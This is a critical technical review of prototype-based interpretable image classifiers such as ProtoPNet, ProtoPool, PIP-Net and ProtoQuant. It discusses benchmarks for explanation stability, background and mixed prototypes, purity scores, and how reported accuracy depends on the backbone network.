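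The benchmark's attack does show that pixels outside the box can change the match and sometimes the predicted species, whereas a receptive field only shows which pixels could matter. A good result is less conclusive, because the search may have missed a damaging change.

The benchmark doesn't test whether the box moves when one real background replaces another, so it can't measure how often an ordinary explanation misleads users. It is better suited to comparing training methods for the same network.

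### Should users see boxes or maps?

FunnyBirds provides evidence from milder changes. It is a set of computer-generated birds with removable beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Researchers can delete one part at a time, measure how much the network relies on it, and compare the result with the part's importance in the explanation.

In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) objected to how the framework represented ProtoPNet. It filled each prototype's box with a single value, while other methods could use detailed heat maps. In one example, a box covered nearly the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, when the value should have been 0. Opłatek and colleagues instead multiplied each similarity map by its prototype's weight and added the results.

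The framework's measure of correctness is based on rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

correctness = 1/2 + 1/2 × (average rank correlation between stated and measured importance)

Opłatek and colleagues reported that switching from boxes to maps raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.73. They later found an error in the published FunnyBirds code and added an erratum. With the error fixed, boxes score 0.75 and maps 0.83 (correlations of 0.50 and 0.66), so most of the reported improvement came from the error.

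| Check | Boxes | Summed similarity maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (single deletion) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity (target sensitivity) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Completeness: distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Completeness: controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Completeness: preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Completeness: deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Scores on three of the completeness checks, which test whether an explanation includes the parts that matter, fell slightly. Opłatek and colleagues argue that boxes had scored too well because they mark too many parts as important. This is plausible, since a box around the whole bird can't leave out any part of it. But it means they count higher scores as evidence for maps while explaining lower ones as corrections.

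Rymarczyk and Zieliński recommend similarity maps for evaluating prototype networks, but they also co-wrote the benchmark that warns about those maps. The two positions are partly compatible, because a map carries more information than a box drawn around its peak, and a sum over all prototypes may rank a bird's parts fairly well even when individual maps are imprecise. But a single map still isn't accurate to the pixel, because it comes from the same enlarged grid as the box.

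The advice may also depend on the backbone. In their original experiments, which used their own code and models, summed maps scored 0.73 for correctness with ResNet-50, but 0.48 with VGG-19 and 0.49 with DenseNet-169. A random ordering would score 0.5 on average.

### ProtoQuant's steadier scores

*ProtoQuant*, which Zieliński co-wrote in February 2026, addresses the instability that the benchmark exposed. Unlike ProtoPNet, the model keeps its pretrained backbone frozen. The first stage of training, which doesn't use class labels, produces a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes, with about ten per class as a rule of thumb. Training assigns each feature vector from the training images to the prototype at the smallest angle to it, then moves that prototype closer to the vector.

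In the second stage, the codebook stays fixed while training sets the weights that connect codes to classes, none of which may be negative. At each location z of the image, the score for code c is its share in a competition with all the other codes:

score = exp(α · cos(z, c)) / sum over all codes c′ of exp(α · cos(z, c′))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and α controls how sharply the codes compete. As in ProtoPNet, only a code's highest score in the image counts towards the decision.

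Results on the misalignment benchmark depend heavily on the backbone. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, in which each patch's representation can include information from every other patch, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network. The table also includes the prototype models ProtoViT and InfoDisent.

| Network | PLC (%) | PAC (%) | PRC | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
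| ProtoQuant, DeiT-S | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 85.21 | 84.86 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72 | 6.80 | 0.34 | 87.92 | 86.19 |
| ProtoViT | 21.68 | 2.92 | 1.28 | 85.40 | 82.80 |
| InfoDisent | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13.66 | 83.66 | 67.21 |

The attack hardly affects ProtoQuant's predictions, which is a real advance over untreated ProtoPNet. The claim that ProtoQuant has the best overall stability is weaker, because the comparison leaves out the treated networks from 2024. TesNet with masking had a PAC of 0.1% and a PLC of 9.0%, so it roughly matched the DeiT-S version of ProtoQuant on PAC and beat both versions on PLC. However, it used an older backbone and was less accurate. The comparison also misreports ProtoTree's results, repeating ProtoPNet's figures for everything except PLC.

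In the DeiT-S version, the score stays almost constant, but the box moves about as much as ProtoViT's. This can happen because the score is a maximum over the whole grid, so if a code matches well in several places, the best location can change while the best score stays the same. *ProtoQuant* attributes the high PLC to inaccurate methods of visualising prototypes. That may be correct, but it amounts to accepting the original criticism, because the visualisation is what users see. By contrast, InfoDisent's boxes and scores barely change, but other prototypes overtake the original one and accuracy falls by more than 16 points.

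*ProtoQuant* also describes its prototypes as "grounded" in the training data. In ProtoPNet, that word has an exact meaning because each prototype is projected onto a real feature vector. *ProtoQuant* describes no such projection. Its loss pulls each code towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, and that average need not match any of them. Users see the training patches closest to the code. On average, only 47% of a code's ten closest patches on CUB show the same body part, about the same as for ProtoPNet.

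The codes are therefore grounded in the looser sense that they summarise features that occur in the training images. Replacing each code with its nearest real feature vector would make ProtoQuant meet ProtoPNet's standard, but it would reduce accuracy by an amount that someone would have to measure. Even then, the vector would come from a cell that can depend on much or all of its photograph, while the user would see only a small patch.

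## Unwanted prototypes and the cost in accuracy

Even if a prototype's patch and location were right, it could still be useless to someone reading the explanation. It might show a twig instead of a bird, repeat what other prototypes already show, or stand for a wing in one photograph and a head in the next. Zieliński's group has tried several remedies, some of which make the network less accurate.

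### Background, duplicates and mixtures

*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows the ten prototypes that a ProtoPNet learned for the American goldfinch. Five show background and at least two show nearly identical wing patterns, which leaves at most three for the rest of the bird. In another example, six of the ten prototypes show almost the same piece of wing.

Background prototypes are most worrying in medicine. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net that learned to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones. Some of its prototypes show the lesions themselves, but one shows coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign lesions. A patient whose malignant lesion is photographed with a coloured patch might wrongly be told it is benign. The prototype made this shortcut visible, whereas an opaque network could have learned it without anyone noticing. Developers should therefore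 fix the model and not just hide the prototype.

Michalski and colleagues show a mixed PIP-Net prototype whose closest training patches include both throats and heads, in different colours. Another mixes heads with wings.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on the same ResNet-50 backbone and found that prototypes in all three tended to cover several body parts. They also tested Chen and colleagues' automatic method for removing background prototypes. On CUB it removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, but the rest overlapped the background about as much as before. Their training set-up left the models 5 to 10 points less accurate than in the original papers, so better-trained networks might have cleaner prototypes.

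### Merging prototypes that respond alike

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, tackled duplicates across classes. In their example, Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow each have their own eye prototype, although one would do for both. Because ProtoPNet's training pushes such look-alikes apart in latent space, ProtoPShare ignores the distance between them and compares how they respond to the training images:

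similarity of p and q = 1 / sum over all training images of (score of p − score of q)²

A prototype's score on an image is its highest score anywhere in that image. Suppose prototype A scores 4, 1 and 3 on a training set of three images, and prototype B scores 3.5, 1.5 and 3. The squared differences add up to 0.5, so the similarity is 1/0.5, or 2. A prototype that scored 1, 4 and 1 would have a similarity to A of only 1/22, or about 0.05.

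ProtoPShare starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges the most similar pairs of prototypes in steps of, say, 5% or 10% of the prototypes. In each pair, it deletes one prototype, lets that prototype's class use the other, and adds the two sets of weights. It retunes the final layer before the next step. In one case, it merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings.

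With a ResNet-34 backbone, cutting 2,000 prototypes to 400 in this way gave 74.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start. Merging by distance in latent space was less accurate once many prototypes were gone. But even random merging worked surprisingly well until about half were gone, so good accuracy after merging is weak evidence that the merged prototypes meant the same thing.

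Another weakness of the rule is that it compares scores but ignores where in the image they occur. If the same birds always have a yellow throat and a yellow belly, a throat prototype and a belly prototype could respond almost identically and be merged.

Lin and Wright's comparison on a DenseNet-161 backbone is fairly favourable to ProtoPShare. Their coverage measure rises when more prototypes fall on annotated body parts and when the prototypes together capture more of those parts. ProtoPShare scored 0.594, compared with 0.443 for ProtoPNet, but lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Its diversity score, which falls when prototypes overlap or are spread unevenly across parts, barely improved, from 0.152 to 0.184.

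### A shared pool and focal similarity

ProtoPool avoids the separate merging stage. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) give the network a pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species, and each species has ten slots. A slot begins as a set of probabilities over the pool, and training gradually pushes one probability close to 1. A penalty discourages filling two of a species' slots with the same prototype. If all the slots are in use, each prototype serves about ten species on average.

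Sharing reduces duplication but does nothing to keep prototypes off the background. For that, ProtoPool relies on focal similarity:

focal similarity = highest score in the image − average score in the image

The table gives four invented examples on a grid of 49 cells.

| What the prototype matches | Scores in the grid | Average | Focal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred leaves everywhere | 6 in one cell, 5.5 in 48 | 5.51 | 0.49 |
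| Wing stripe | 6 in one cell, 0.5 in 48 | 0.61 | 5.39 |
| Twig | 6 in two cells, 0.5 in 47 | 0.72 | 5.28 |
| Large yellow belly | 6 in 20 cells, 0.5 in 29 | 2.74 | 3.26 |

ProtoPNet would give all four a score of 6. Focal similarity nearly eliminates the leaves, as intended. But the twig scores almost as well as the wing stripe, and better than the belly, which is a real feature of the bird. The formula penalises matches that are spread out, whether or not they are on the bird, so it can't exclude a compact background cue, such as a small coloured patch beside a skin lesion.

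Rymarczyk and colleagues tested focal similarity with 40 experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, who each answered 60 questions, half about birds and half about cars. Workers saw a training image with and without a prototype's heat map and rated how salient the highlighted feature was, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.66 for ProtoPool, 2.85 for ProtoPool with ProtoPNet's similarity score, and 2.87 for ProtoTree. ProtoPool's accuracy was almost the same with focal similarity (85.5%) as without it (85.3%).

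This is good evidence that the highlighted features look more distinct. But the formula rewards concentrated heat maps, and people may simply find a small bright spot more noticeable than a diffuse glow. The workers didn't judge whether the feature belonged to the bird or whether a new image matched it.

Schlinge and colleagues measured how much of each highlighted region lay outside the bird, and the share was largest for ProtoPool among the three models. They suggest that sharing prototypes between species encourages this, because many species appear against the same kinds of background. A prototype of leaves can be useful across ten species even if it is of little use for any one of them. ProtoPool did better on a dataset of animals with several labels per image, so sharing may suit some tasks better than it suits telling similar birds apart.

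Schlinge and colleagues also found that ProtoPool's final layer on CUB had about one negative weight for every two positive ones. ProtoPool's designers had presented it as classifying only from the presence of features, and they start training without negative weights. In this replication, the last stage of training evidently introduced them.

### Letting users correct the prototypes

Michalski and colleagues, including Zieliński, address mixed prototypes with YoursProtoP, a method that lets users split a PIP-Net prototype in two. It first groups the feature vectors of each prototype's strongest patches, flags a prototype as suspicious if it has at least two separate groups, and ranks the flagged prototypes by how different their groups are.

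The user then labels the patches as concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP copies the prototype and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, while training both not to respond to patches that belong to other prototypes. The rest of the network stays frozen, apart from a brief retuning of the two copies' weights in the final layer.

For the user study, Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people through the online platform Prolific, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Participants examined the ten most suspicious prototypes and split those they considered inconsistent, which took six to ten minutes on average.

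| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The first column shows that the automatic search finds prototypes that people also consider mixed. Participants saw only the worst candidates, so it doesn't estimate how common mixed prototypes are. The second column probably overstates the method's success, since participants were rating their own corrections and had no sham split to compare them with. The low agreement on pets is the best argument for personalising the process, although Michalski and colleagues think it may reflect prototypes that contained more than two concepts.

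Accuracy on CUB stayed at 84.3% after ten automatic splits, but that is a small change to a PIP-Net, which has hundreds of prototypes. On the computer-generated FunnyBirds dataset, the researchers tested larger numbers of splits, and accuracy fell as they made more.

Splitting also doesn't remove shortcuts. If a prototype mixes beaks and branches, YoursProtoP can separate them, but the branch prototype remains in the model. An earlier method, ProtoPDebug, by Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues, is better suited to this problem. According to Elhadri and colleagues, its users flag misleading prototypes, and an extra training loss stops the network from learning them again. The two methods complement each other, and Bontempelli and two ProtoPDebug co-authors also worked on YoursProtoP.

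Removing a shortcut may well lower measured accuracy, but the model isn't necessarily worse. If the test photographs contain the same coloured patches as the training photographs, a model that ignores the patches will score worse on the test but may still be safer in a clinic.

### Checking whether a prototype shows one part

Purity offers a check on mixed prototypes that doesn't depend on users' opinions. It is the share of a prototype's ten closest patches that show the same annotated body part. *ProtoQuant* lists these averages for training photographs from CUB:

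| Model | Purity |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | 0.35 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.44 |
| ProtoQuant | 0.47 |
| PIP-Net | 0.92 |

By this measure, neither ProtoPShare nor ProtoPool improved on ProtoPNet, and ProtoPool was clearly worse. A prototype shared by about ten species has more opportunities to match different parts. ProtoQuant's small lead over ProtoPNet means little because purity varies so much between prototypes.

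PIP-Net's large lead is partly due to its set-up. It used a grid of 28 by 28 cells, while the others typically used 7 by 7, and its training adjusted the whole backbone. When *ProtoQuant* tested a PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid and a mostly frozen backbone, purity dropped to 0.35. The type of backbone matters too, since Michalski and colleagues cite a purity of 0.63 for the ordinary PIP-Net with ResNet-50.

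Purity doesn't penalize duplicates, so ten identical beak prototypes would all get perfect scores. It also considers only the ten patches closest to each prototype. Schlinge and colleagues found much lower consistency for PIP-Net across all matches in the test set, although they also used the coarser grid.

Training with class labels may contribute to poor prototypes, because it rewards any feature that separates the classes. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) learned prototypes from unlabelled heart recordings and assigned them to diagnoses afterwards. Human evaluators preferred these prototypes to ones learned with labels. ProtoQuant also learns its prototypes without labels, but its purity suggests that this is not enough to give each bird prototype a single meaning.

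### What prototypes cost in accuracy

Published accuracy figures are easy to misread because the backbone and its pretraining can matter more than the prototypes. ProtoPool's 85.5% on CUB is a good example. It comes from a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while most competing models started from ImageNet. The ProtoPool paper's results look different when grouped by backbone:

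| Backbone and pretraining | ProtoPool | ProtoPShare | ProtoPNet | TesNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 80.3% | 74.7% | 79.5% | 82.7% | – |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 81.5% | 73.6% | 78.6% | 82.8% | – |
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 85.5% | – | – | – | 82.2% |

Rymarczyk and colleagues write that ProtoPool surpasses even TesNet on CUB, but with the same backbone and pretraining, ProtoPool's accuracy is 1.3 to 2.4 points lower. It still beats ProtoPNet with about an eighth as many prototypes, which is a good result. ProtoPShare also uses fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but its accuracy is about five points lower.

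The replication by Schlinge and colleagues did not reproduce ProtoPool's advantage over ProtoPNet. On the bird dataset CUB, ProtoPool reached 67.3% accuracy, ProtoPNet 70.2% and PIP-Net 74.0%. On cars, ProtoPool and ProtoPNet were nearly level at 83.3% and 82.6%, with PIP-Net ahead at 85.8%. The altered training may have hurt some models more than others, but the results make ProtoPool's original lead on birds look fragile.

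Later papers repeat the 85.5% without mentioning the different pretraining. *ProtoQuant* lists it alongside results from ImageNet backbones. For cars, it gives 91.6%, the score of five ProtoPools combined, although a single ProtoPool reached 88.9%.

LucidPPN, ProtoQuant and PIP-Net are easier to compare because all three have results with ConvNeXt-Tiny. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same backbone.

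| Dataset | LucidPPN | PIP-Net | ProtoQuant | Opaque classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 81.5% | 84.3% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| Cars | 91.6% | 88.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Dogs | 79.4% | 80.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Flowers | 95.0% | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

LucidPPN, which processes colour separately from shape and texture, is less accurate than PIP-Net on birds and dogs but more accurate on cars and flowers. Pach and colleagues point out that colour is of little use in identifying a car's model, and LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone was as accurate on cars as the whole network. The same reasoning can't explain the gain on flowers, where adding the colour branch improved accuracy.

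ProtoQuant comes within a percentage point of the opaque classifier on all four datasets, so the accuracy objection is much weaker here than it was for ProtoPNet. It has an advantage over PIP-Net because it replaces only the final layer of an already trained classifier. With ResNet-50, the accuracy loss on CUB is somewhat larger, with ProtoQuant at 82.5% and the opaque classifier at 84.5%. *ProtoQuant* also reports 85.9% for Q-SENN and 85.4% for ProtoArgNet, two competing interpretable models in its ResNet-50 group, although differences in pretraining could again affect the comparison.

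ProtoQuant also works on ImageNet, where earlier prototype networks struggled. With ResNet-50 it reaches 77.86% accuracy, about three points below the opaque model's 80.85%. The gap is 1.3 points with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

Zieliński's colleagues Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor had already applied a model to ImageNet in *InfoDisent* (2024). It keeps the backbone frozen and recombines its channels so that each one responds to a single concept. They report that the model matches ordinary classifiers, but *ProtoQuant* reports that it reaches only 67.80% with ResNet-50. With ConvNeXt-Large, InfoDisent and ProtoQuant are practically tied. Zieliński is not an author of *InfoDisent* or of SIDE, a related 2025 model that the same three researchers worked on.

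Some newer rivals are more accurate and have better prototypes. Lin and Wright's model, DAPL, ties each of a class's ten prototypes to a separate attention head, a component that learns its own way of relating parts of the image. It also penalises matches outside a mask of the bird. With DenseNet-161 it reached 81.7% accuracy on CUB, compared with 76.1% for ProtoPNet, and raised diversity from 0.152 to 0.427. Accuracy was highest when the penalty allowed some background, perhaps because a cell at the edge of the bird contains both bird and background.

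### The price of a short explanation

A model's high accuracy can depend on far more prototypes than anyone would read. Schlinge and colleagues counted the prototypes that scored at least a tenth as high as the strongest one in each photograph. On CUB, the average per photograph was 1,348 for ProtoPNet, 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIP-Net. ProtoPool's smaller pool is an improvement, but about four-fifths of its prototypes met that threshold in a typical photograph.

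*ProtoQuant* measures how much accuracy falls when the model uses fewer codes. The ConvNeXt-Tiny version reaches 87.76% on CUB with all its codes, but only 67.21% when each species is limited to its ten most heavily weighted codes. The full model's decisions therefore often depend on codes outside the top ten, and a user who sees only the strongest few misses part of the reason.

Fine-tuning after the cut restores accuracy to 86.07%, still with ten codes per species. That is 1.7 points below the full model, a small loss for an explanation someone could check. But fine-tuning appears to change the codes themselves, so the stability and purity that *ProtoQuant* reports for its frozen codebook may not hold for this shorter version.
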